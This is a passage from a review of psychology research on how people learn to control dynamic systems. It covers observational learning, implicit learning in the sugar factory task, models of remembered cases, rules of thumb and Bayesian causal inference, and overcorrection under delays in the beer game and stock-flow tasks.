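The students in Osman's 2007 experiment learned to control the tank without having operated it. But in earlier studies by Dianne Berry in 1991 and Yuh-shiow Lee in 1995, people who had watched someone else control a system controlled it worse than people who had practised it themselves. Osman argues that the instructions caused this difference. Berry had discouraged watchers from testing hypotheses, and Lee's watchers had to learn a rule passively.

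To test this, Osman compared learners who acted with learners who watched, giving some in each group a specific goal and others a non-specific one. The type of goal affected how well they later controlled the system, but whether they had acted or watched made no difference. In a further experiment with 96 people (*Seeing is as Good as Doing*, 2008), Osman asked some actors and some watchers to describe what happened as conditional statements, such as "if this input goes up, that output falls". In both groups, this improved people's control, knowledge of the system and insight into their own performance.

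Watching someone else can even be better than reviewing one's own work. *Positive transfer and Negative transfer/Anti-Learning of Problem Solving Skills* reports experiments in which people solved two control tasks with the same structure but different presentations. People who repeated their own learning phase before the second task got worse, while those whose second learning phase differed from the first improved. Any new information in the different trials probably doesn't fully explain this, because changing the instructions produced the same pattern. People may examine a record less critically if they think it is their own.

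Watching has limits, though. In Osman and Speekenbrink's hormone experiment, the predictors, who had only seen another person's doses, controlled the system like beginners at first. They needed exact doses in a noisy system, whereas knowing the links helps an operator much more in the water tank. *The Role of Observational Learning in Automated Instruction of Complex Tasks*, an older study of flight training, found a similar contrast. On a task that demanded little thought, people who had practised did better than those who had only watched, who did no better than those who had done neither. On a task that required strategy, women who had watched performed as well as women who had practised. The study reported this benefit only for women, which makes it less convincing as a general rule, but it is reasonable to expect people to pick up a strategy by watching more easily than the feel of a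 control stick.

These experiments don't show that people can learn a system by supervising it for long periods. The students who watched the water tank saw 12 short trials, clicked to reveal each result and knew that a test was coming. The inputs also kept changing, so the students could learn something from every trial. An operator who watches a well-run plant may see an almost constant output for a whole shift. As Kennaway's simulation showed, good control can hide the effects of the actions the operator would need to learn about. The studies also tested people soon after training, so they didn't measure how long the knowledge lasts.

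### What people report and what their choices show

*Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty* compared how much learners said they explored with a model of what they did. The 47 students were free to decide how to learn. They controlled a patient's neurotransmitter level with three hormones, much as in Osman and Speekenbrink's experiment. The random steps had a standard deviation of 16 for one group and 32 for the other.

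Everyone first practised exploration (testing their ideas about the hormones) and exploitation (trying to reach the target) for ten trials each. They then had 80 trials to learn however they wanted, followed by two control tests of 20 trials each. About 80% of each group said they had preferred to start by exploring. On average, the group with less noise reported having explored on about 48 of the 80 trials, and the group with more noise on about 36.

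In the control tests, the two groups did equally well. The scoring compared the target with the result each set of doses would have produced without noise, so luck on a particular trial did not affect the scores. In both training and testing, people most often changed one hormone at a time.

The model learns from success and failure. If the output moves closer to the target, the model counts the trial as a success and becomes more likely to choose similar doses again. For each hormone, it draws a bell-shaped curve centred on the dose just used, with a standard deviation of 10. After a success with a dose of 40, a dose of 50 gets about 61% as much credit as 40 does, and a dose of 60 gets about 14%. The model then updates the strength of each possible dose:

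after a success: new strength = (1 − γ) × old strength + γ × curve

after a failure: new strength = (1 − γ) × old strength − γ × curve

The number γ sets how much the latest trial counts. If it is 0.8, the latest trial makes up 80% of the new strength. The model has one value of γ for successes and another for failures, so it can represent someone who reacts more strongly to one than to the other. Next, it mixes in some of the strengths of the other two hormones, to allow for people who learn that "high doses work" without distinguishing between hormones. Finally, it chooses a dose with this probability:

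chance of a dose = e^(K × its strength) / the sum of e^(K × strength) over all doses

K measures exploitation. Suppose there were only two doses, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2. If K is 0, the model is equally likely to pick either dose. If K is 5, it picks the stronger one 88% of the time, and if K is 10, 98% of the time.

The researchers found the values of γ and K that best matched each participant's choices. K was lower in training than in the tests, so people explored more while learning. K did not differ significantly between the two noise levels, although the groups had reported exploring different amounts.

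The article gives three possible reasons for this: people may remember their strategies poorly, they may lack insight into how they learn, or the training may not have taught them the difference between exploring and exploiting. It considers a problem with the method more likely, because participants gave one estimate at the end instead of reporting on each trial.

The model's definition of exploration may also explain some of the mismatch. To the participants, exploring meant testing ideas, but in the model it means choosing doses with less regard for how well they have worked. Someone who carefully tries one hormone at a time and someone who moves the sliders at random could therefore have similar values of K. The model also doesn't account for the output level when a dose succeeded. With a target of 62, a dose of the hormone that lowers the level helps when the level is 178 but makes things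 worse when it is 50. A participant who responded sensibly to the current level could therefore appear erratic under the model. Even without these problems, a study of 47 people could easily miss a modest difference in K.

The mismatch is a good reason not to use people's overall estimates to measure how much they explored, but it doesn't show that those estimates were wrong. A better test would be to ask people before each trial which idea, if any, they were testing, and then check whether the doses they chose could test it.

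The model did show that the group with less noise changed their choices more after a trial that took the output further from the target. The article suggests that this group felt more responsible for the result, while the group with more noise blamed the system. But failures are also less informative in a noisier system, because a large random step can spoil the result of a good decision. People who had learned how noisy the system was would have been right to react less to each failure, whoever they thought was responsible.

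## What people learn: remembered cases, rules of thumb and causal knowledge

The first surprising finding in research on the sugar factory was also a gap between what people report and what they do. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) ran three experiments in which people controlled a simulated system and then filled in a questionnaire about it. In a typical question, the current output was 6,000 tons and the next workforce was 900, and people had to predict what the factory would produce (the correct answer was 12,000 tons). Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering the questions, whereas verbal instruction improved only their answers.

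People who controlled the system well even tended to answer questions about it worse. Nine of the ten correlations between control and answers were negative, with an average of −0.31, although only one was statistically significant on its own. Broadbent and colleagues came to distinguish two ways of learning. One is selective, takes effort and produces knowledge people can report. The other, which psychologists call implicit learning, passively registers which events occur together and produces knowledge people can use but not describe.

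The factory task counted any output within one unit of the target as a hit, so even random choices could score some hits. Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, simulated 100,000 people who chose the workforce at random. These simulated participants averaged 5 hits in 40 trials, or just under 4 in 30. Most real participants do better, so they seem to have learned something.

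Buchner and colleagues simulated people who hired 900 workers on every trial and found that they averaged 10.3 hits in 30 trials. The 38 students did worse, averaging 7.6 hits in the first 30 trials and 9.1 in the next 30. Without noise, hiring 900 workers every time would never score a hit from the usual start, but noise sometimes brings production close to 9,000 tons, where it may stay for several trials. Someone can therefore easily beat random choice without knowing anything about how the factory responds. Five of the students said that producing 9,000 tons took about 900 workers.

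Luck also made individual scores unreliable. The simulated people who always hired 900 workers got anywhere from 0 to 29 hits, because each had different random steps. Berry and Broadbent's participants also had different random steps, so some of the good controllers may have been lucky.

### Whether the knowledge is unconscious

Buchner and colleagues had a simpler explanation for the negative correlations. Someone who keeps production near 9 sees the same few transitions repeatedly, while someone who controls it badly sees what happens from many starting points. The questionnaire covers the whole range, so the worse controller is better prepared for it. In the second block of trials, students who had seen more different transitions had fewer hits (a correlation of −0.40) and more correct answers (0.37). On average, the students had seen only about 20 of the 144 possible transitions in that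 block.

The correlation between hits and answers was only −0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero. It was −0.73 among 28 of the 38 students, but the researchers had picked out this group using the same two scores, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In a second experiment, with 81 students, those whose target changed in every block saw more transitions than those with a constant target (39.5 against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24). They may have seen each transition too rarely to remember it.

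Other evidence for implicit learning doesn't depend on these correlations. Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, describe an experiment by Stanley and colleagues, who asked learners after each block of ten trials to explain how to do the task. New participants then tried to follow the explanations. When a learner's control suddenly improved, the explanation they gave at that point was no more useful than their earlier ones. Explanations helped only if learners gave them at least four blocks after the improvement.

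Dienes and Fahey had 20 people control the sugar factory for 80 trials and then showed them each of the 12 possible outputs. In one task, people chose a workforce to bring that output to the target. In the other, they said whether the output had come up before. They chose correctly more often for outputs they had met in training (26%) than for new ones (7%), but recognising an output made no difference to whether they chose correctly. Dienes and Fahey concluded that people were using memories they weren't aware of. However, remembering that an output had come up wouldn't help people control the factory unless they also remembered what they did about it.

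Squire and Frambach found that people with amnesia at first controlled such systems as well as anyone else, which is hard to explain if control depends on consciously recalling earlier trials. Dienes and Fahey see this as evidence for implicit memory of particular trials, while Fum and Stocco cite it as evidence that people don't rely on remembered trials at all.

There is good evidence that people can often do the task before they can explain it, but much weaker evidence for two kinds of learning that work against each other. Participants in the sugar factory task also know from the start that they have to find out how the factory behaves, whereas participants in most other research on implicit learning don't know there is anything to learn.

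Researchers have built four main types of model to explain what people's knowledge consists of, which is a separate question from whether people can report it.

### Remembered cases

People may simply remember particular trials. In Taatgen and Wallach's model, each trial leaves a record of the output before, the workforce and the output after. If the factory has just produced 2 and the target is 9, the model looks for a record that starts at 2 and ends at 9. It can also use a near match, with a penalty:

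similarity of two outputs = smaller output / larger output

penalty = M × the sum of (1 − similarity) for the starting and final outputs

M scales the penalty for a mismatch. Suppose that in the best available record, 5 workers took the output from 1 to 8. The similarities are 0.5 and 0.89, so the penalty is 0.61 × M. The model hires 5 workers, which produces 8 if there is no noise and counts as a hit.

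Instance-based learning theory, which Gonzalez and colleagues developed, blends several cases instead of retrieving one. It gives each possible action a value:

value = the sum of (weight × outcome) over the remembered cases

weight = e^(activation / 0.5) / the sum of e^(activation / 0.5) over all the cases

activation = −0.25 × ln(age) − M × (1 − similarity) + noise

The last line applies to a case that has occurred once, and repetition would raise its activation. The values 0.5 and 0.25 are defaults from *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026). Suppose the factory has just produced 7, the target is 9, and an operator considering 8 workers remembers three trials with that workforce. The outcome is the distance from the target, written as a negative number. The example sets M to 2 and leaves out the noise.

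| Remembered case | Trials ago | Similarity to now | Activation | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output went from 7 to 9 | 16 | 1 | −0.69 | 38% | 0 |
| Output went from 6 to 10 | 4 | 0.86 | −0.63 | 42% | −1 |
| Output went from 12 to 4 | 2 | 0.58 | −1.01 | 20% | −5 |

The value of hiring 8 workers is 0.42 × (−1) + 0.20 × (−5), or about −1.4. If 9 workers had a value of −3, the model would choose 8 over 9 about 90% of the time with the default settings.

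Hiring 8 workers after an output of 7 is exactly right, but blending in cases that don't fit makes it look worse. The model doesn't represent how a high output regularly lowers the next one. It works well only when the operator has recently faced situations much like the present one.

Small changes to the formula can affect the weights. *AIBL* (2026) multiplies each weight by the similarity instead of subtracting a penalty from the activation. With the same rate of forgetting, this would raise the weight of the worst match in the example from 20% to 31%. A modeller must also decide which features of a situation count towards similarity. In *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (2025), the model learns which features matter by giving more weight to those that carry more information about the outcome.

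A beginner has no cases to remember, so models of this kind need another way to make their first choices. Taatgen and Wallach's model and an earlier one by Dienes and Fahey both begin with simple habits, such as adding up to 200 workers when output is too low. These habits account for 86% of people's first ten choices. Dienes and Fahey's model stores only successful trials, and it did worse than people when it stored every trial. It also counts outputs of 8 and 10 as successes, although participants didn't know that these counted. Taatgen and Wallach's model fits people's hits about equally well without either assumption.

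### Rules of thumb that succeed more often

Fum and Stocco think that simple habits are almost the whole story. Their model contains no memory of particular trials, only a handful of rules:

- choose a workforce at random
- repeat the last workforce
- repeat it only if it hit the target
- choose the number that matches the target, plus or minus one
- move halfway towards the upper or lower limit of the workforce, depending on whether output was too low or too high

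The model chooses between these rules by their utility:

utility = P × G − C

P is the share of past uses in which the rule succeeded, G is the value of the goal and C is the cost of using the rule. If G is 20 and C is 1, a rule with 3 successes in 10 has a utility of 5, and a rule with 1 success in 10 has a utility of 1. The model usually picks the better rule, but random noise sometimes makes it pick the other. If the worse rule then succeeds, its record becomes 2 in 11 and its utility rises to 2.6. In a simulation with a target of 3, the model improved without learning anything about how workers affect sugar. It repeated the last workforce more often, rising from 29% to 42% of trials, and chose at random less often, falling from 17% to 12%.

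Fum and Stocco tested the model with 93 students and a target of 6,000 tons. They told one group to produce exactly 6,000 and the other to stay between 5,000 and 7,000, but scored both by the wider range. In the second 40 trials, the exact-target group averaged 7.7 hits and the range group 10.0. The model had predicted that the range group would score higher (8.5 against 6.9), because good rules gain strength faster when more outcomes count as successes. However, the exact-target group may also have lost hits by correcting outputs that were already within the wider range, whichever rules they preferred.

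The main weakness of this account is that the modeller has to supply the rules. Holt and Osman note that rules of thumb work by exploiting the structure of a particular environment, so each new task may need a new set. For example, the best approach in the sugar factory is to set the workforce halfway between the last output and the target. None of Fum and Stocco's rules does this, so a model limited to them could never learn it.

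### Calculating an input from the structure

An operator who knows a system's structure can calculate what to do even in a new situation. In Funke's system with two inputs, A and B, the next Y is 2 × A, and the next Z is 3 × A − 2 × B + 0.5 × Y + 0.9 × Z. Suppose Y is 30 and Z is 100, and the operator wants them to be 40 and 120. Only A affects Y, so A must be 20. With B at zero, Z would then become 60 + 15 + 90 = 165, which is 45 too high. Each unit of B lowers Z by 2, so B must be 22.5.

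Incomplete structural knowledge helps less. Someone who knows only that A raises both outputs and B lowers Z can tell which way to change each input but not by how much, and has to find the amounts by trial and error. Holt and Osman describe a model that represents the links explicitly and calculates the inputs in steps like these. It can simulate people with different amounts of knowledge, and its results compared well with human data.

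The calculation fails when it becomes too long to do in one's head, or when the system changes before the operator has finished. A single extra link can make it much harder. If B also affected Y, the operator could no longer work out A first and would have to solve two equations together.

### Inferring causes with Bayes' rule

An operator who hasn't been told a system's causal structure has to infer it. The ideal method is Bayes' rule, in which the operator gives each possible structure a probability, multiplies that probability by how likely the latest observation would be under that structure, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

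When Holt and Osman reviewed the field in 2017, nobody had yet used such models for control. Davis, Bramley and colleagues then built one for a task with three on-screen sliders (*A Casual Model Approach to Dynamic Control*, 2018). Participants moved one slider to try to keep another in a green zone. Each slider drifted towards a level set by the others. Any slider could push any other up, down or not at all, which makes 729 possible structures.

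Suppose the control slider is at 100 and the target slider is at 0. In one step, a positive link would raise the target slider by 10 on average, a negative link would lower it by 10, and no link would leave it where it is. Each step also adds random jitter with a standard deviation of 5. The target slider rises by 6.

| Possible link | Expected change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
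| Positive | 10 | 33% | 60% |
| None | 0 | 33% | 40% |
| Negative | −10 | 33% | 0.5% |

One observation almost rules out a negative link but provides little evidence for choosing between the other two possibilities. If the sliders returned to the same positions and the target rose by 6 again, the probability of a positive link would be 69%. To choose an action, the model predicts where each possible move would take the target over the next three steps under every structure. It weights these predictions by the structures' probabilities, then picks the move most likely to keep the target in the zone.

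Davis and colleagues compared this model with a much simpler controller, which adjusts the input according to the current error and the sum of past errors. That controller only has to learn whether the control slider pushes the target up or down. Thirty people each controlled 12 systems, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data which model described people's behaviour better. In a later project, *Human dynamic control under changing goals*, Davis, Bramley and colleagues (2020) expected people to adapt to information about changing goals. The information affected neither how well people inferred the causes nor how well they controlled the system, and simple reactive models fitted their behaviour best.

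Full Bayesian inference is probably too demanding for people, because even four sliders would allow 531,441 possible causal structures. *The Paradox of Time in Dynamic Causal Systems* offers evidence that people simplify the problem by picking out the events that their own actions trigger and inferring causal links from those.

People also seem to look for causes they can use. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), 80% of adults and 73% of children who had to "make things bigger" chose the machine that gave them control over size. In a 70-person experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), participants started with fine detail and moved towards a coarser level with just enough detail for their goal. Participants who used this level more also reached their goals more often, though this doesn't show that simplifying helped them.

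### Comparing the four accounts

| Account | Fit to people's behaviour | New target, same system | New system | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered cases | Close in the sugar factory | Works if stored cases cover it | Little use | Prompt results in situations that recur |
| Rules of thumb | Close in the sugar factory | Works if the same rules succeed | Works if the same rules succeed | Prompt success or failure |
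| Calculation from structure | Good in small linear systems | Works by recalculating | Needs the new structure | The current state, once the structure is known |
| Bayesian learning of causes | Worse than reactive rules where goals change | Works by recalculating | Has to learn again | Any informative change, even without a target |

When Fum and Stocco switched the target halfway through, most of what students had learned carried over to the new one. Students who moved from 9,000 tons to 3,000 averaged 12.8 hits in the second phase, close to the 13.2 averaged by those who had aimed for 3,000 from the start. Students who switched in the other direction averaged 8.7, compared with 9.3 for those who always aimed for 9,000. Both groups that switched also did better than beginners with the same target.

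Fum and Stocco argue that this counts against the idea that people rely on remembered cases, because cases from one target should be nearly useless for another. That is true of Dienes and Fahey's model, which stores only successes. Taatgen and Wallach's model also stores failures, so a trial that aimed for 9 but produced 3 becomes useful when the target changes to 3. Even so, Holt and Osman report that rules of thumb predicted performance under changed conditions better than this model did. In a simulated radar task the result was reversed, so neither account has a general advantage.

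Researchers can also mistake the effect of a harder target for a failure to generalise. According to Fum and Stocco, Marescaux's *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) reported that people who had trained with a target of 9,000 tons answered questions about a target of 6,000 less well. Fum and Stocco's model predicts that 6,000 is a harder target for everyone. Their students did somewhat worse with it, but the difference was only marginally significant.

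The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict about learning by watching. If people learn which of their own rules succeed, they should gain nothing from watching somebody else, and in Berry's 1991 study the watchers gained nothing. Taatgen and Wallach, however, had 20 observers click through the record of another student's 40 trials. When the observers took over, they averaged 5.0 hits in their first 20 trials, compared with 3.65 for students who started without watching. This supports the account that people learn by remembering cases, at least when observers pay attention. Having to click may have kept these observers attentive.

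For transfer to a new system, Schoppek and Fischer have the best evidence. Their two control tasks had different structures, so neither remembered cases nor structural knowledge from one could help much with the other. They calculated transfer by comparing the benefit of practising the other task with the benefit of practising the same one:

transfer = (score after the other task − score without practice) / (score after the same task − score without practice)

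On Dynamis2, the task that runs in real time, people without practice averaged −0.21. Those who had practised MicroDYN, where the system waits for the participant, averaged −0.03, and those who had practised Dynamis2 averaged 0.24. Transfer from MicroDYN was therefore 40%, because the MicroDYN group's advantage over people without practice (0.18) was 40% of the Dynamis2 group's advantage (0.45). People who had practised Dynamis2 scored 6.8 on MicroDYN, about the same as the 6.9 scored by those without practice.

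People probably carried over the PULSE strategy of setting all the inputs back to zero and watching. Those who had started with MicroDYN used it 5.2 times on average when they explored Dynamis2, compared with 1.9 times for those who hadn't. Schoppek and Fischer had expected little transfer from Dynamis2, because its speed leaves people less attention for learning anything general. None of the four accounts includes knowledge of strategies like PULSE unless a modeller adds it.

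### When knowing the structure helps

Berry and Broadbent's verbal instruction did not improve people's control, although telling people a system's structure should help if they control it by calculation. Goode (2011), in *Determinants of the Control of Dynamic Systems*, lists several German studies from the 1980s and 1990s that also found no significant benefit. Some researchers concluded that structural knowledge doesn't matter for control, while others suggested that people can only use it after some practice with the system.

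Goode's own experiments, which used instructions designed not to overload people's attention, gave contrary results. People without structural knowledge scored no better than randomly generated inputs, and increasing their knowledge improved their control. However, small increases in the system's complexity lowered scores to the bottom of the scale. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were better at both acquiring and using the knowledge.

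These results probably conflict with the sugar factory results because the systems differ in size. The sugar factory is small enough that a few dozen trials can cover most of the transitions that matter near the target. The hormone experiments have three inputs that each run from 0 to 100, so an operator will rarely meet the same situation twice. Remembered cases are then much less useful, and the operator needs some idea of how the inputs work. Structural knowledge should also help when part of a system fails. Davis and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment by Hagmayer and colleagues in which people adapted sensibly after parts of a simple causal structure stopped working.

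Even in larger systems, good control doesn't always require much structural knowledge. In Schoppek and Fischer's experiment, structural knowledge of Dynamis2 correlated at 0.41 with control performance, so differences in knowledge accounted for only about 17% of the variance in performance. Within each of the three systems, the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. One participant with much less structural knowledge than average still brought both outputs close to their targets. Others drew the structure correctly but controlled the system badly, perhaps because they couldn't use the diagram to choose inputs before the system changed again.

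## Delays and accumulations, and why people overcorrect

Operators can understand a system's structure and still control it badly if they lose track of actions they have taken that have not yet had their effect. Suppose a shopkeeper has 80 items in stock and wants 100. Nobody is buying any, and deliveries take three steps. At each step, the shopkeeper orders the difference between 100 and the current stock, without counting items already on order.

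| Step | Stock | Already on the way | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 140 | 0 | 0 |

The stock ends up 40 over the target. At step 2 the missing 20 items are already on their way, so a shopkeeper who counted those items would order 20 only once, and the stock would stop at 100.

### Sterman's ordering rule and the beer game

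John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, compares this mistake to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a 1989 article with the same title, Sterman proposed a rule for how people manage stocks of any kind:

order = L + α × (S′ − S − β × SL), or nothing if the result is negative

L is the amount the operator expects to lose from the stock, for example through sales. S is the current stock, and SL is the supply line, which is everything ordered but not yet received. S′ is the target level, including an allowance for goods that need to be on the way to replace future sales. At each step, the operator orders a share α of the gap and takes into account a share β of the supply line.

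The shopkeeper expects no sales, so L is 0 and S′ is 100. They order the whole visible gap (α = 1) and ignore the supply line (β = 0). If β were 1, they would order 20 once. If β were 0.34, they would order 20, then 13.2, then 8.7, and end up with a stock of about 122.

Operators also have to estimate L. Sterman assumed that they adjust it after each step:

new L = θ × latest demand + (1 − θ) × old L

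Sterman tested the rule with the beer distribution game, which MIT had used for nearly thirty years to teach management students. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews it. An order takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, players pay $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe a customer. The players may not discuss their plans.

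Customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from the fifth week on, but only the retailer sees this. Because demand changes only once, one adjustment would be enough, but orders and stocks swung up and down over about 21 weeks, and the swings grew along the chain. The table gives averages for 11 teams. The benchmark is the lowest cost that the ordering rule achieved in simulations when it used only the information that players had.

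| Position | Highest weekly order (cases) | Average β | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 0.36 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 0.36 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 0.39 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 0.25 | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | – | 0.34 | $2,028 | $204 |

The teams' costs were ten times the benchmark, which came from the rule with α and β both set to 1. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in each player's orders, so it describes the players' behaviour fairly well. Of the 40 players whose β Sterman could estimate, nine ignored the supply line completely and only five counted more than two-thirds of it.

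One factory player who ignored the supply line ordered 65% of the visible gap each week. Their orders rose to 50 cases a week, and they ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another factory player received even larger orders but counted the whole supply line, and the orders they placed varied less than the orders they received.

Sterman discarded 37 of his 48 game records because the players had made bookkeeping errors. The most extreme games were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the remaining 11 probably make players look a little better than they were.

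After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. They had mistaken swings caused by the players' own orders for changes in customer demand. Many said they needed better demand forecasts. These would not have solved the problem, because a manager who knows exactly how much beer customers will want next month will still order too much if they forget what is already on its way.

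The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders from one end of a supply chain to the other. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the effect still occurred in a supply chain game when all players were told how customer demand varied and the usual operational causes were removed.

The swings also occur when people work alone. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, each person made investment decisions in a simulated economy, with complete information and no time limit. The same rule accounted for 85% of the variation in their decisions, and they too neglected actions that had not yet taken effect.

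Real production shows a similar pattern. In the United States between 1947 and 1987, the output of consumer goods typically deviated from its trend by about 6% and the output of raw materials by 10%. But Sterman doubts that individual managers forget their own orders. A more plausible explanation is that they don't know what their competitors have started. If ten developers each see a shortage of offices and each build enough to fill it, the city will have far too many, even though each has kept track of their own building.

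### Smaller corrections in a cold store

The shopkeeper could not send surplus items back, but operators who can correct in both directions can turn a single overshoot into a growing swing. In the cold-store task, participants regulate the temperature of a simulated storeroom that responds late to their settings. In a simplified version, the storeroom is at 12 degrees and should be at 4, and each adjustment changes the temperature once, three steps later.

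| Adjustment at each step | Temperature on steps 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The whole gap | 12, 12, 12, 4, −4, −12, −12, −4, 12, 28 |
| A fifth of the gap | 12, 12, 12, 10.4, 8.8, 7.2, 5.9, 5.0, 4.3, 3.9 |
| The whole gap, minus adjustments still to take effect | 12, 12, 12, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

In the first row, the operator keeps cooling until the temperature reaches 4, but two more rounds of cooling have yet to take effect. They then overcorrect in the other direction, and by step 10 the storeroom is hotter than when they started. An operator who keeps count of earlier adjustments, as in the third row, reaches the target at step 4 and stays there.

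The second row shows another way to avoid overcorrecting. The operator still ignores earlier adjustments but makes much smaller corrections, so fewer degrees of change are still to come at any moment. This operator doesn't need to know how long the delay is but takes longer to reach the target.

People seem to learn the task in a similar way, without working out the delay. Holt and Osman describe a model in which the operator starts with a rule of thumb that sets the correction in proportion to the error, and changes the rule slightly after each failure. The model reproduces how participants gradually gain control.

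### Late reports and a badly run town

When reports reach Brehmer's fire chief late, the chief must keep count of past orders and also estimate what they have achieved.

In Brehmer's fire-fighting experiments, reviewed in *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, delays made control worse. In a 1991 experiment with Allard, participants did not take longer over decisions or use information differently when there were delays. They also did not delegate more decisions to the units, although delegating would have helped because a unit's leader can see the fire directly. In an earlier experiment of Brehmer's, people did take more time when there were delays, so it is less clear that they failed to notice the added difficulty.

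Later experiments support the case for delegation. *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjurström and Bakken, 2022) reports that simulated firefighters were more efficient when nobody gave them specific orders. Delegation removes the reporting delay from most decisions, so the chief doesn't need to compensate for it. But somebody still has to decide how many units to keep back for the next fire, and a unit leader in the north can't see what the south will need.

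In Lohhausen, Dörner's simulated town, the mayor had almost unlimited power but many connected problems. Dörner listed what the less successful mayors tended to do:

- they shifted from one goal to another
- they clung to a single goal that seemed achievable
- they refused to make decisions
- they blamed others for failures
- they delegated responsibility inappropriately

Some of these habits may be reactions to delay. A mayor who sees no result from a housing policy may turn to another problem before the policy has had time to work, or stick to problems where results come quickly. The beer game players who blamed their customers may also have been reacting to delay.

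Evidence about better performers comes mainly from other simulations, such as Moro, which researchers used to compare managers with students. In another comparison, economic aid professionals with six to eight years of experience did better than postgraduates about to enter the field, and were better at taking conflicting goals into account.

It is hard to tell which of these habits cause failure and which follow from it, because a mayor whose town is collapsing has more failures to blame on others and more reason to abandon a goal. Lohhausen was also such a large simulation that separating good performers from poor ones was partly a matter of judgment. The beer game is better evidence about delays because Sterman could measure one specific error, β, and simulate what would have happened without it.

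### Misjudging how a stock follows from its flows

A supply line is itself a stock, because orders fill it and deliveries empty it. It keeps growing as long as orders exceed deliveries, even if orders are falling. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) tested whether people understand this relation between a stock and its flows when there are no delays and nothing to control.

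Participants saw how many customers entered and left a department store each minute, and had to say when the store was fullest and emptiest. The table gives the numbers from a short version of the task. Participants did not see the last row.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
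| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Number inside compared with the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

People can answer the questions without calculating the last row. The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest around minute 7, when the two flows are equal. It then loses more people than it gained, so it is emptiest at the end.

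The first participants were 173 graduate students at MIT, who saw a 30-minute version as a line graph. All had taken calculus, and 71% had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% knew when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the moment when the store was filling or emptying fastest, which would be minutes 2 and 9 in the short version.

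Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, meaning that people assume a stock has the same pattern as its flows. In a later experiment, they asked 282 students to draw the number of people in the store over time, and 46% got it wrong. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows.

The same assumption can mislead people about climate change. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If emissions fell by a quarter from that level, the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising, because more would still be entering than leaving. Most adults in earlier experiments expected the amount to follow the same pattern as emissions.

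Cronin and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the errors. Students did not do significantly better on a short version with far fewer numbers. Replacing the store with a bathtub or two moving cars made no significant difference either, although that experiment had only 47 participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

They also tried to motivate 32 students by letting them leave as soon as all their answers were right. On the first attempt, 16% knew when the store was fullest and 13% knew when it was emptiest, no better than students did without this incentive. Experimenters marked the wrong answers and let the students try again. More than 80% eventually answered each question correctly, but some were still wrong after an hour. On the third attempt, nine of the remaining 23 found when the store was fullest. They may have learned something from the marking, or they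 may have eliminated the other obvious points on the graph.

In an exercise that was meant to help, 37 students had to write down how many people were in a store after each of five minutes. The store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. Almost half of the students got it wrong, and most of those wrote the change each minute (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) instead of the total (5, 10, 15, 20, 25).

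### Misunderstanding, rule of thumb or display

Sterman sees such errors as misperceptions of feedback. In his view, people do not recognise that their own actions cause later changes in the system. They treat each problem as a new event from outside, and so look for the solution in the wrong place. The department store results suggest that some of the difficulty is more basic, since that task involves no feedback.

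Other researchers put more emphasis on how well simple rules work in ordinary life. A carpenter can keep hitting a nail until it is flush with the wood, because each blow takes effect at once and β doesn't matter. Holt and Osman argue that researchers should judge people against what is humanly possible, using models with realistic memory and attention, rather than against a mathematical optimum.

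Sterman also thinks the ordering rule is sensible. It requires little knowledge of the system, and an operator who orders too much will eventually correct the error. The two sides disagree about how to describe someone who uses the rule with the wrong settings. The benchmark in the beer game is a reasonable standard, because it used only the players' information and arithmetic they could have done in their heads. However, nobody told them the best settings, and most of what they needed to learn about the delay became clear only after they had ordered too much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use an unsuitable rule when they face an unfamiliar delay, but weaker evidence that they can't learn a better one.

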